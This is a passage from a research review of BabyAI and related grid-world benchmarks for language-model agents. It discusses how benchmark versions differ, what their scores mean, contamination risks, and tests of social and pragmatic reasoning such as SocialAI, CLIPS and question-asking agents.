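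BabyAI may hide this weakness because the version in these experiments lists the valid actions at every step. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models can come to depend on that list. Reinforcement learning in BabyAI raised a 7-billion-parameter model's BabyAI score from 67.0 to 88.8 but lowered its score in a simulated online shop from 28.6 to 10.3. They attribute the drop to the lack of such a list in the shop. A 3-billion-parameter model improved in the shop after the same training but got worse in ALFWorld, so the losses don't follow a simple pattern. The high scores that trained models reach in BabyAI, such as the 96.67% that *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports for a 7-billion-parameter model, are therefore poor evidence of how they would perform with a different set of actions.

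Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, found what looks like the opposite of the 2023 results. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld by reinforcement learning and then reworded only the instructions. One 7-billion-parameter agent completed 95.8% of tasks with the original instructions, 89.2% when the rewording kept the object names, and only 12.1% when the rewording replaced those names with synonyms, as in "put a novel in the end table" for "put a book in sidetable". Most rephrasings of the requested action did little harm, although questions and hints did more.

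The two sets of results are consistent, because in both studies the agents did well as long as they could match identical words or produce the phrases they had practised. Carta and colleagues renamed objects in both the command and the view, so the names still matched. Kim and colleagues renamed them only in the command, so the agent had to work out that the "book" in front of it was the "novel" it had been asked for. For actions, Carta and colleagues changed the phrases that the agent had to produce, while Kim and colleagues changed only how the user described the task, so the agent could still use the phrases it had practised.

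After training, the ALFWorld agents could still usually match synonyms to object names. When Kim and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models a complete list of object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, the models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, about as often as before training. Yet when the right object was in view, they took it only 20% to 56% of the time if the instruction used a synonym, compared with over 90% if it used the original name.

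Part of the difficulty is reasonable, because when an agent is asked for a novel and sees a book, an unopened drawer might still contain something called a "novel". Kim and colleagues therefore wrote a separate program that estimates whether a better match is likely to turn up. When that seems unlikely, the program replaces the word in the instruction with the name of the object the agent has seen. This raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without retraining. The equivalent test in BabyAI-Text would be to ask for a "vermillion key" while the view still lists a red one.

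## Scores of general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model can attempt BabyAI missions without any training in the grid if a prompt describes the room and lists the possible actions. Published success rates range from under 5% to over 94%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers use the name "BabyAI" for tests with quite different requirements.

### One name for several tests

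*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as agents in six games, including BabyAI. It uses the five mission types from BabyAI-Text, the text wrapper by Carta and colleagues. The model chooses among six actions, all of BabyAI's basic actions except "done".

*LLM-BabyBench* gives the model a description of the whole grid and one question about it, so the model never acts step by step. *AgentGym-RL* lets the model act, but with commands such as "go to red ball 1", where the number distinguishes objects of the same kind. The prompt in *AgentBoard* (2024) already had actions of this form. *Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentGym-RL's version with half as many turns. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses Carta and colleagues' original prompt instead.

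| Version | What the model receives | Actions | Limit | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues | objects in view, as text; up to 16 observations | six basic actions | dozens of steps | five types of mission | completed or not |
| Deußer and colleagues | objects in view, as text; three observations | six basic actions | 64 or 128 steps | the same five types, 250 missions | completed or not |
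| *AgentGym-RL* | objects in view and valid actions, as text | turns and steps, plus "go to red ball 1" and similar | 20 turns; 10 for Ning and colleagues | 90 missions in six groups | completed or not |
| *LLM-BabyBench* | whole grid, as text | none | one written answer | three tasks on 16 levels | correct final position, working route or working subgoals |

Setups also vary within these versions. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses four of BALROG's five mission types, but its agent can request an object's location or a map of the grid, so it has much less to remember. *PriorZero* (2026) runs BabyAI through the same software as AgentGym-RL and uses a continuous reward, so an average of 0.8 would not necessarily mean that the agent completed 80% of its missions.

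### What a "go to" action takes over

The GoToRedBall run in the first section took ten basic actions, but it could take four with AgentGym-RL's commands. The agent turns right, moves forward and turns left, which brings the ball into view, and then chooses "go to red ball 1". The software works out the route and carries out the other seven actions.

The model still has to search for the ball, but once it is in view, the model only has to find the action containing the words "red ball", which are also in the instruction. Functional grounding, as Carta and colleagues defined it, would include knowing that four steps forward, a right turn and two more steps lead to the ball. In this version the software supplies that knowledge, and the text wrapper had already removed the need to recognise the ball, so a simple "go to" mission now tests very little grounding.

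With "go to" actions, an agent also needs fewer turns to succeed without reading the instruction. Trying nine objects one by one takes about 45 basic steps, but only nine "go to" actions and a few turns to look around. That fits within 20 turns and would be tight within 10.

The prompt in *AgentBoard* includes the rule that a locked door opens only with a key of the same colour. BabyAI's original agents had to learn this rule from demonstrations or rewards, whereas a model given the prompt only has to apply it.

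The list of valid actions can reveal more than the prompt's writer intended. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, the simulated household from the previous section. They deleted the text of every observation but kept the list of actions, and the strongest of six open models still solved 75% of unseen games. The list shows whether the target object is present, so the agent can search one place after another without reading any description. Similarly, if "go to red ball 1" appears on BabyAI's list only when the ball is in view, a model could complete many missions from the list alone.

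Three models have scores on both BALROG and AgentGym-RL:

| Model | BALROG, basic actions | AgentGym-RL, "go to" actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.0% | 77.8% |

The two sets of missions and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the smallest model scored more than twice as high on AgentGym-RL as on BALROG, even though some AgentGym-RL missions lead through several rooms, which should make them harder. Its low score on BALROG probably has more to do with finding its way to objects than with understanding the instruction.

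OpenAI's o3 (2025) has the highest score in *AgentGym-RL* among models given no further training, at 94.4%. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned in the previous section from 66.7% to 96.7%, and *AgentGym-RL* presents this as outperforming o3. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 missions, in which the trained model would have completed 87 and o3 85, a difference too small to show that either is better.

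Four of the six groups contain only five missions each. On SynthLoc, which uses location phrases, GPT-4o scored 60% and o3 scored 100%, a difference of two missions.

Some of the scores probably reflect trouble with the interface. DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models in the comparison, scored 56.7%, far below the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It also failed all five missions in a group where almost every other model passed at least two. DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to have understood "go to the red ball" less well than the small Llama model did. A more plausible explanation is that its answers didn't match the required action format, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

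### BALROG's missions in 2024 and 2026

In Paglieri and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o had the highest text score, 77.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.0% and the smallest Llama model 8.0%. The models gave each action without first writing out their reasoning. If a model output an action that didn't exist, the software reported the error and carried out a default action, so a formatting mistake wasted a step but didn't end the mission. The models had particular trouble putting one object next to another.

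These scores are now out of date. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same five types of mission to GPT-5.4-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and let it reason before each action. The researchers dropped four of the types because the model already did too well on them to measure any improvement. On the fifth type, where the agent must pick up one object and go to another in the right order, it succeeded about 67% of the time.

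Huang and colleagues then let the agent build a library of small programs over 200 practice missions. After every ten missions, a second copy of the model used code to search the mission records, and wrote or revised programs for the agent to use. With these programs, the agent's success rate rose to nearly 100%, and it wrote about an eighth as much text per mission.

One of the programs handled instructions like "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball", which Carta and colleagues' model had also failed to follow in 2023. The second copy tested possible sentence patterns on old instructions and found that "after" reverses the order of the tasks. When Huang and colleagues removed its ability to run code, it wrote no such program and left the order to the language model, which got it wrong in two in thirty missions (6.7%).

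The plain agent failed about a third of its missions, so misreading the order probably explains only a minority of its failures. Most of the improvement must then have come from programs that helped the agent move around, such as one for approaching an object that is hidden, blocked or off to one side. The test allowed 30 calls to the model. A plain agent uses one call for each basic action, while an agent with programs can carry out many actions in one call. Huang and colleagues report that a higher limit would not have meaningfully changed the results. That is plausible, since BabyAI's bot needs only about 12 actions for such a mission, and an agent that hasn't finished after 30 has probably lost track of its task.

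The score of nearly 100% also came from a different kind of system than the plain agent. This system interprets the instruction using a fixed list of sentence patterns, somewhat as SHRDLU did, except that a language model wrote the rules. The approach works well for a language with as few constructions as Baby Language. However, the programs didn't help every model equally. Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.4-mini before any learning, but its final success rate was lower with the programs than with a method that only revised the agent's written instructions.

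Huang and colleagues left out the largest models because of the cost, but on the four easier types, a larger model could hardly have done better than the small one. The number of runs also limits how finely BALROG can rank strong models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, which takes its figures from the official leaderboard, each model attempts each task between 5 and 25 times, or 25 to 125 BabyAI missions in total. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, the standard error would be 4.4 points with 25 missions and 1.9 points with 125, so a lead of two or three points near the top is weak evidence that one model is better.

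### The same missions with a short memory

Deußer and colleagues tested models on the same five types of mission in September 2026 and got much lower scores. They compared Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and only chooses from a list of options, with two ordinary language models. To make the language models choose in the same way, they took the most probable of the six basic actions without any written reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B completed 16.8% of missions, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B completed 4.8%.

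| Type of mission | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Average actions by BabyAI's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 50% | 48% | 5.3 |
| Pick up | 26% | 14% | 6.7 |
| Pick up, then go to | 18% | 16% | 12.2 |
| Open a door | 8% | 6% | 16.1 |
| Put next to | 2% | 0% | 11.4 |
| All | 20.8% | 16.8% | 10.3 |

The models often chose the right action at the start. Jev's first action matched the bot's in 52% of missions, compared with 17% for a random choice among six actions. From the seventh action on, the match rate fell to 7%. By then the agent had usually walked up to an object or a wall and was still trying to move forward. After the first step, 96% of Jev's forward moves left its view unchanged.

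The design of the test makes such loops very hard to escape. After a few blocked moves, the three observations in the prompt are all the same and so are the two actions, so the next prompt is identical to the last. A model that always takes the most probable action must then repeat itself until the mission ends. Jev's 21,764 steps required only 2,497 different requests. A random agent would eventually turn away, and Carta and colleagues' random agent did almost as well as Qwen, with a success rate of 15% on a mix of the same mission types.

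Carta and colleagues wrote this prompt for agents that would learn the effects of their actions from rewards, so it doesn't explain that walking into an object does nothing. Deußer and colleagues therefore added BALROG's instructions, which describe each action and advise against repeating one that changes nothing, and tested Jev again. Jev turned more often, and its success rate rose from 20.8% to 25.6%, but the increase could be due to chance. A longer memory might not have been enough either. In ALFWorld, where Jev received the full history of its actions, it still repeated the same action with the same result at least ten times in a row in 21 of 134 games.

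A 17% score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow BabyAI's instructions. Deußer and colleagues themselves expect that the two ordinary models would do better if they could reason before answering. Huang and colleagues' agent could reason first and could see its whole history. This may explain much of why it scored far higher, although it also used a different model.

### Adding pictures

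Paglieri and colleagues also ran their tests with a picture of the current situation added to the text. GPT-4o's score fell from 77.6% to 62.0%, and most other models' scores fell too. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 50% to 18%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 68% to 82%.

GPT-4o's loss is too large to be due to chance, but Claude's 14-point gain could easily be luck. The margins of error imply that each of Claude's scores comes from only 50 missions, compared with 125 for each of GPT-4o's. The scores of the 90-billion-parameter Llama model are also uncertain, because two sources disagree. BALROG's *Baby AI*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, gives 55.2% from text and 28.2% with pictures, while the paper gives 72.0% and 66.0%.

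Because the text stayed in the prompt, the models didn't need the picture. A lower score means that the picture interfered with the model's use of the text or that the model relied on the picture when it should have relied on the text. It doesn't measure how well the model could have played from the picture alone. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024) describes a version that comes closer to measuring that, in which the agent sees the room from above as an image of 200 by 200 pixels. This version also simplifies the task, because the agent sees the whole room at once and never has to search.

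All these picture tests date from 2024, so they say little about current models.

### Tracking, planning and breaking down a task

*LLM-BabyBench* uses three tasks to test separately some of the abilities that a full mission combines. The model receives a description of the whole grid, including the coordinates of every object, so it doesn't have to explore.

In *Predict*, the model receives a starting position and a list of actions and must state the agent's final position and direction. For the GoToRedBall run, the list would be right, forward, left, forward four times, right, forward twice. The correct answer is column 5, row 4, facing south. The model needs the rules of movement but has no instruction to understand.

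In *Plan*, the model receives a target and must write the full list of actions that takes the agent next to it. The software then carries out the list in the grid, and any route that works counts as a success.

In *Decompose*, the model receives an ordinary BabyAI instruction and has to break it into the kind of subgoals that BabyAI's bot uses. For "go to the red ball" in an open room, one subgoal with the ball's coordinates is enough. If the ball is behind a locked door, the list also has to include fetching the right key and opening the door. A modified BabyAI bot, which can see the whole grid, then carries out the subgoals.

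The tests used models available in May 2025. On *Predict*, some of them did very well with short, simple missions, but all of them lost accuracy on harder levels:

| Model | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5% | 94.3% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 84.7% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 95.0% | 65.5% | 61.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 85.0% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 41.3% |
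| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.9% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Harder levels have longer action sequences, and length alone could explain much of the decline. A model with an error rate of one action in 200 would get 97.5% of five-action sequences right, but only 67% of eighty-action sequences. The newer models tested on Grid-Bench, the 2026 test described in the section on unseen combinations, also became less accurate as the list of changes grew longer.

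Scores on "open", "pick up" and "put" missions were about the same as on "go to" missions, because the answer consists only of the agent's position and direction, which picking something up doesn't change. A model could be wrong about the location of every object the agent moved and still give the right answer, as long as none of them blocked the agent's path.

*Plan* was much harder for some models. GPT-4o succeeded less than 30% of the time even on the smallest grids, with rooms of size 8 and up to seven obstacles. Qwen3 and a reasoning version of Llama reached nearly 80% on those grids, but no model reached 50% on the medium or large ones. GPT-4o's result is surprisingly low given its 77.6% on BALROG, where it also had to find its way to objects. The main difference is probably that BALROG gives feedback, so a model that turns the wrong way can see the result and turn back. In *Plan*,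 one wrong turn early in the list can make all the later steps fail.

*LLM-BabyBench* scores *Decompose* in two main ways. The first lets the bot add any subgoals that the model left out, which is lenient because the bot can solve every mission in the benchmark from a direct translation of the instruction. The second lets the bot use only the model's own subgoals. Under this stricter rule, only Claude and Qwen3 ever succeeded on missions where the bot would normally have to add seven to nine subgoals, and no model ever succeeded where it would have to add ten or more.

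Neither *Predict* nor *Plan* tests whether a model understands instructions, and in all three tasks the model is given the full grid, so it doesn't have to search. The results are most useful for explaining failures on other benchmarks. For example, if a model can break an instruction down into the right subgoals but can't write a working route to a nearby ball, the wording of the mission probably isn't why it fails on BALROG.

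### What the models may already know

BabyAI's code has been public since 2018, and descriptions of its rules, sample prompts and records of successful runs have appeared since. If a model was trained on large amounts of public text and code, its training data may therefore include material about BabyAI.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that memorising missions would be of little use, because the software generates each one afresh and a model is unlikely to meet the same one twice. This is true of most levels. A six-by-six-cell room with nine objects has more than 10²⁰ possible starting states. But the simplest level, GoToObj, has only one object, of one of eighteen kinds, and the agent can start in any other cell facing any of four directions. That gives 36 × 35 × 4 × 18 = 90,720 different missions, so the million demonstrations that the 2018 agent trained on would have included nearly all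 of them.

Generating new layouts doesn't keep test missions out of a model's training data if the test set is fixed and public. *LLM-BabyBench* has published its missions, and the *Plan* data include the bot's list of actions for each, so a later model could have been trained on both the questions and the answers.

Generating new missions changes only the arrangement of the room. The rules, the available actions, the phrases of the text wrapper and the grammar of the instructions stay the same. A model whose training data included a few hundred records of BabyAI runs may have learned that a locked yellow door needs a yellow key, and that "after" means the task named second comes first. This prior exposure doesn't matter if the question is only whether the model can complete BabyAI missions, but it does matter for the claim that the model can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves from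 instructions and experience.

There is some evidence that remembered text is not the main reason for high scores. When Gu and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with meaningless tokens, the BabyAI scores of most models they tested changed little, so those models can't have depended much on familiar phrases. Qwen3.8-27B kept walking into the same object despite anything it may have read about BabyAI.

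A more direct test would be to change one of the rules and state the change in the prompt, for example by making red keys open blue doors and blue keys open red ones. To open a blue door, a model that follows the prompt would use a red key, while one that relies on the usual rule from its training would look for a blue key.

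## Experiments that add other agents and unclear requests

The missions described so far have commands but no speaker. Baby Language has no verb for bringing something to somebody, because the agent is alone in a BabyAI room. Between people, the meaning of a request often depends on its social context, that is, the facts about the speaker, the listener and others (such as their aims, beliefs, roles and conventions) that affect how to interpret the words.

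Suppose that a room contains a red key and a blue key, and that Anna tells an agent, "bring me the key".

| What else the agent knows | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| Anna is standing at a locked red door and can see both keys | bring the red key |
| Anna is tidying up and can see only the blue key | bring the blue key |
| Anna is standing at the locked red door but can see only the blue key | tell her that the blue key won't fit, or bring the red one and explain |
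| Anna and the agent were just talking about the blue key | bring the blue key |
| Nothing favours either key | ask which one she means |
| Ben has told the agent to leave the keys alone | find out who decides about the keys |
| Ben needs the blue key to get out of a locked room | tell Anna before taking it |

In the first two rows, the agent can work out the answer from Anna's goal and what she can see. In the third row, her goal and what she can see point to different keys because she has a false belief about which keys there are. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic inference, in which a listener works out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and the speaker's likely aims.

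A BabyAI score doesn't measure any of this, because the early verifier would accept either key for "pick up the key" in every row. gSCAN avoids the problem by design, since exactly one object fits each description.

### Whether physical reference can come first

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, argue that nobody can learn a language fully without taking part in social life. They describe five "World Scopes" that a learner might draw on: curated collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, physical action, and the social world. Each supplies something the one before it lacks. Video can show what a plate looks like, but a learner may have to throw a few to find out whether a paper or a ceramic one flies better. For the social world, they borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who sees the word "BULL" painted on a fence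 can infer, by thinking about why somebody would have painted it there, that there is a dangerous animal in the field on the other side.

Bisk and colleagues list BabyAI's grid world among the environments for physical action, but it fails their test for that scope. The test excludes any learner whose possible actions and consequences one could list in full, and BabyAI has seven actions with fixed effects. Their test for the social scope is stricter because the learner must need a human's cooperation to reach its goals.

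Part of their case looks weaker now, because in 2020 they thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns, and language models have improved enormously since then. But developers also train those models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is a limited form of social feedback, so the success of language models doesn't show that text alone is enough.

A defender of grid worlds can reply that it is reasonable to study physical reference first. An agent that can't tell a red key from a blue one will fail Anna however well it understands her, and failures are hard to diagnose when a test needs both abilities at once. This is compatible with the view of Bisk and colleagues, who call for incremental work and point out that even a world of blocks can involve difficult concepts. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Jacob Andreas, also helped to create BabyAI and gSCAN respectively.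 But the reply assumes that an agent can add social understanding later to what it has learned about objects, an assumption that experiments with scripted characters have tested.

### Three tests with scripted characters

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021), in *SocialAI*, criticise BabyAI and gSCAN for having a single, rigid form of interaction, in which the agent receives an instruction and never speaks. They put scripted characters into MiniGrid rooms of eight by eight cells and gave the agent a small set of sentence templates, such as "Where is …", with words to fill the gap. Their agent was the BabyAI 1.1 network with an added output for speech. Three of the tests show most clearly what went wrong:

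- In *TalkItOut*, the agent must leave through the right one of four doors by saying "Open sesame" in front of it. Two guides will name a door, but one of them lies. A wizard knows which guide to trust, and answers only if the agent first asks how the wizard is.
- In *CoinThief*, a thief demands all of the agent's coins. There are six in the room, and the agent must hand over exactly as many as the thief can see. The thief sees a square of five by five cells, while the agent sees seven by seven.
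- In *Help*, an Exiter has to leave through one of two locked doors, and a Helper on the other side of the room has to press the switch that unlocks it. The agent trains only as the Exiter, and the test then puts it in the Helper's place.

The team trained each type of agent sixteen times on each test, using a different random seed and 30 million steps each time. With that many runs, the results are unlikely to be due to luck. One version of the agent received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for finding new sentences or objects. Another could not observe the characters.

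| Test | Standard agent | With exploration bonus | Unable to observe characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| CoinThief | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| CoinThief, with the coins the thief can see marked | 81% | 75% | not tested |
| Help, as Helper | 12% | 11% | 15% |

On TalkItOut, the standard agent did exactly as well as choosing a door at random. On CoinThief, seeing the thief raised the score by only seven points. Marking the coins that the thief could see raised it by 36, so the main difficulty was working out what was visible from the thief's position. Kovač and colleagues treat CoinThief as a test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others. An agent could also solve it by geometry, using the thief's cell and direction, without attributing a false belief to the thief.

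The agents scored almost perfectly as Exiters in Help within two million steps, but as Helpers they scored no more than 15%, although pressing one of the two switches at random would have succeeded about half the time. They kept behaving like Exiters and only occasionally hit a switch by accident.

### Failing to understand and failing to explore

The 25% on TalkItOut might come from too little exploration rather than trouble with social reasoning, since an agent that never speaks to a guide can't discover that guides are useful. *SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of TalkItOut alone, separated these explanations by removing the liar. The standard agent still scored 25%, but with a bonus for hearing new sentences it scored 99.6%. In the room without a liar, the agent could learn to ask for directions and follow them, and had failed only because it explored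 too little.

When the liar was present, the agent with the bonus scored 23.6%. Kovač and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of inferring bad intentions, but the score is too low for that to be the whole explanation. An agent that always followed the first guide it met would find the right door about half the time. The trained agent can't have been following either guide, let alone judging which one to trust. Contradictory advice may have made the connection between directions and rewards too weak for it to learn.

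Two years later, the same group's *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger set of environments in which the agent has to find and eat an apple with the help of a scripted partner. In one task, the partner said "Hot" or "Cold" depending on how near the agent was to the right object, but only after the agent had made eye contact and said "Help, please". Agents that faced this task from the start failed. Agents that began with easier versions, some of which required no greeting, overcame the exploration problem and learned the full task without any exploration bonus.

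Other failures remained after the agents had explored enough. In one experiment, a partner pointed to one of two objects, and touching the wrong one blocked both, so the agent couldn't succeed by trying each in turn. The agents learned to follow pointing with five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers. Separately, with no partner present, they learned to use a door. They succeeded 95.2% of the time in training, but when the partner pointed to one of two doors, they succeeded only 45.2% of the time, no better than guessing. They had learned both skills but could not combine them. This is evidence against the assumption that social understanding can simply come later, though only for small networks trained from scratch.

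The group also repeated the role-swapping test in a fairer form. In a 2012 study by Fletcher and colleagues, children who had practised one role in a joint task learned the other role faster, while apes did not. The grid version also measured learning speed, using a task in which one participant pushes a marble across the room and the other pushes it on to a machine that produces apples. Agents that had practised the second role with a partner learned the first role slightly more slowly than agents that had practised pushing the marble alone. Training on both roles of six other tasks removed this disadvantage but gave the agents no advantage.

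Kovač and colleagues also tested six language models on a text version in which a partner names the colour of the right box. After reading five worked examples, GPT-4 opened the right box in 75% of 20 rooms, while none of the other five models exceeded 25%. When the examples with a partner used other objects instead of boxes, GPT-4 scored 55%. The team concludes that GPT-4 chose at random in the second case, but the two scores differ by only four rooms. GPT-4 could also have found the box by matching the colour word, as in BabyAI-Text.

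### Inferring a goal from actions and words

In these tests the agent needed information from its partner, but the partner's sentences were clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) studies requests like Anna's, which could refer to several objects. In its grid world, a person wants one of four gems, many of them behind locked doors, and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors. The assistant doesn't know which gem the person wants. It watches a few moves, receives one request, and must decide how to help.

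Their program, CLIPS, treats both the moves and the request as evidence about the goal. If each goal g has one plan, the calculation is

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g) × P(u | s_T, g).

Here P(g) is the probability of the goal before any evidence, a₁ to a_T are the person's actions, s₁ to s_T are the grid states in which they took place, and u is the request. The symbol ∝ means the program divides the results by their total so they add up to 1. The full version also allows for different plans and for people who plan more or less carefully.

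A planner estimates Q, the cost of reaching the goal if the person takes a given action. The probability of that action is proportional to exp(−βQ), where a higher β represents a more careful person. With β = 1, a move that makes the route one step longer is about 0.37 times as likely as the best move. To estimate the probability of the request, the program picks out important steps of the plan, such as handing over a red key, and a language model estimates how likely a person is to express them in the request's words.

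Suppose that there are three gems and that Anna says "bring me the red key" after a few steps to the left. There are two red keys. With invented probabilities:

| Anna's goal | Before | Her steps | Her words | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow gem (needs the first red key) | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 73% |
| white gem (needs the second red key) | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.020 | 24% |
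| green gem (needs a blue key) | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% |

Her words and steps together favour the yellow gem. Her words alone would make the yellow and white gems equally likely, at 49% each, while yellow and green would tie at 43% if only her steps were considered.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If Anna needs 10 more steps with the right key and 30 with the wrong one, she will need about 15 on average if CLIPS fetches the first red key and about 25 if it fetches the second. This rule can also favour an action that is useful for several goals. In one of the team's problems, a person asks CLIPS to open a red door when there are two, and it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems.

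The formula counts only the person's actions as evidence. If the assistant also counted its own actions, it might conclude, because it had stood still, that Anna wants something she can get without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for this grid and also gave them to 100 people, each of whom judged 15. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen help that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct help that was chosen.

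| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS, request only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading of the request, carried out efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS fetches the one that leads to the yellow gem. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

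The team gave CLIPS the full map, the rules and a complete list of possible goals, and counted an ideal planner's answers as correct, so its lead over people doesn't mean that it understands requests better. Fetching an unrequested second key is also safe only because the person is certain to want one of four gems. In an ordinary house, the person might want just one key. The method also worked in a simulated household, where the assistant had to infer from three plates on a table that "the forks and knives" meant three of each. But CLIPS checks every possible goal, which becomes impossible when there are very many.

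### Results with newer language models

GPT-4V scored 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. The model is now old, and it received a single picture of each problem and no worked examples.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) tested newer models in the same kind of grid by asking which gem a player was after. One scene was shown under two sets of rules. When each key worked only once, people thought gem B more likely than gem A, while OpenAI's o3 rated the two about equally. When keys could open several doors, people's judgements shifted noticeably, because one key was now enough to reach gem A. The paper's own system, which reasons with an explicit planner, rated A and B equally likely under the new rule, but all the language models in the comparison chose only B. Models that gave reasons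 also made factual errors about the grid, sometimes even when their answers resembled people's. A single scene can't show how common such mistakes are, but changing a rule while keeping the picture is a good way to test whether a model reasons from the rules.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) comes closer to the case of Anna's false belief about the keys. It hides up to two keys in boxes, so an observer has to consider both what the player believes is in the boxes and which gem the player wants. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) has language models work with a partner and infer what incomplete instructions mean.

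Outside grid worlds, *Doing Things with Words* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the action that fitted an utterance's meaning in context. Accuracy was low for every type of utterance, and it made little difference whether the task involved a person's beliefs or one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tests vision-language models in a 3D game with two boxes, one of which contains money. One player knows which box it is, and the other has to work it out over ten rounds from the first player's movements, expressions and occasional answers. Each player has to act on its view of the other, which a quiz about somebody's beliefs doesn't require.

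The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their errors are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which solve far harder reasoning problems.

### Asking for missing information

CLIPS can't ask questions, but its calculation shows when asking would be worthwhile. In the example above, Anna would need about 15 steps on average if the assistant fetched the first red key, compared with 10 if it knew her goal. Asking is therefore better if the question and answer take fewer than about five steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this kind of planning for future work.

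*Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) had already added questions to BabyAI. In one task, the agent must find Mary's toy, which is in one of two boxes, and opening the wrong box ends the mission. The agent can ask an all-knowing program questions made up of a question word, an adjective and a noun. The agent may have to ask what Mary's toy is before it can ask where that object is. The program also answers irrelevant questions, such as those about Tim's toy.

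An agent that could not ask questions succeeded 50.5% of the time, as expected from guessing. Letting it ask questions did not help (49.8%), because it learned not to ask any. Liu and colleagues then added a reward for answers that provided new information about the task, added a notebook that grouped answers sharing words with the instruction, and allowed only questions that used words from those notes. This agent succeeded every time, but removing any one of the three additions lowered its success rate to about 50%. As with TalkItOut, the agent needed an incentive to try communicating before it could learn how communication helped.

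Questions also saved time when they weren't essential. In a task where the agent could find the right object by searching, asking questions cut the average mission from 30 steps to 17. However, success was below 5% on every combination of three tasks, and no agent could do all four together.

*Ask Before You Act* (2022) uses a similar all-seeing program, which answers true or false to statements such as "red door is closed". In both studies, the agent asks about a fact of the world and always receives a truthful answer. The instruction is clear because Mary has one toy, and the agent only has to find out what and where it is. Asking Anna which key she means is different because the answer depends on what she wants, and she may become impatient or not know which key fits.

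### Human partners

All the partners so far have been programs, apart from the people who judged Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' problems. Kovač and colleagues chose scripted characters to test one social skill at a time without the cost of human participants. They acknowledge that the characters have simple internal states and don't adapt much to the learner. A liar in TalkItOut has no motive for lying and no reputation to lose. Template speech leaves out hints, irony, unfinished sentences and corrections, so an agent can treat a phrase such as "Ask Jack" as a signal to approach Jack without understanding it as advice.

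*Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduces CerealBar, a two-player game in which at least one player is a person. A leader and a follower move around a landscape divided into cells and collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader sees the whole landscape and writes instructions in ordinary English. The follower sees only what is ahead but can take more steps per turn, so the two need each other. The team recorded 1,202 games between pairs of people and used most of them to train an automated follower.

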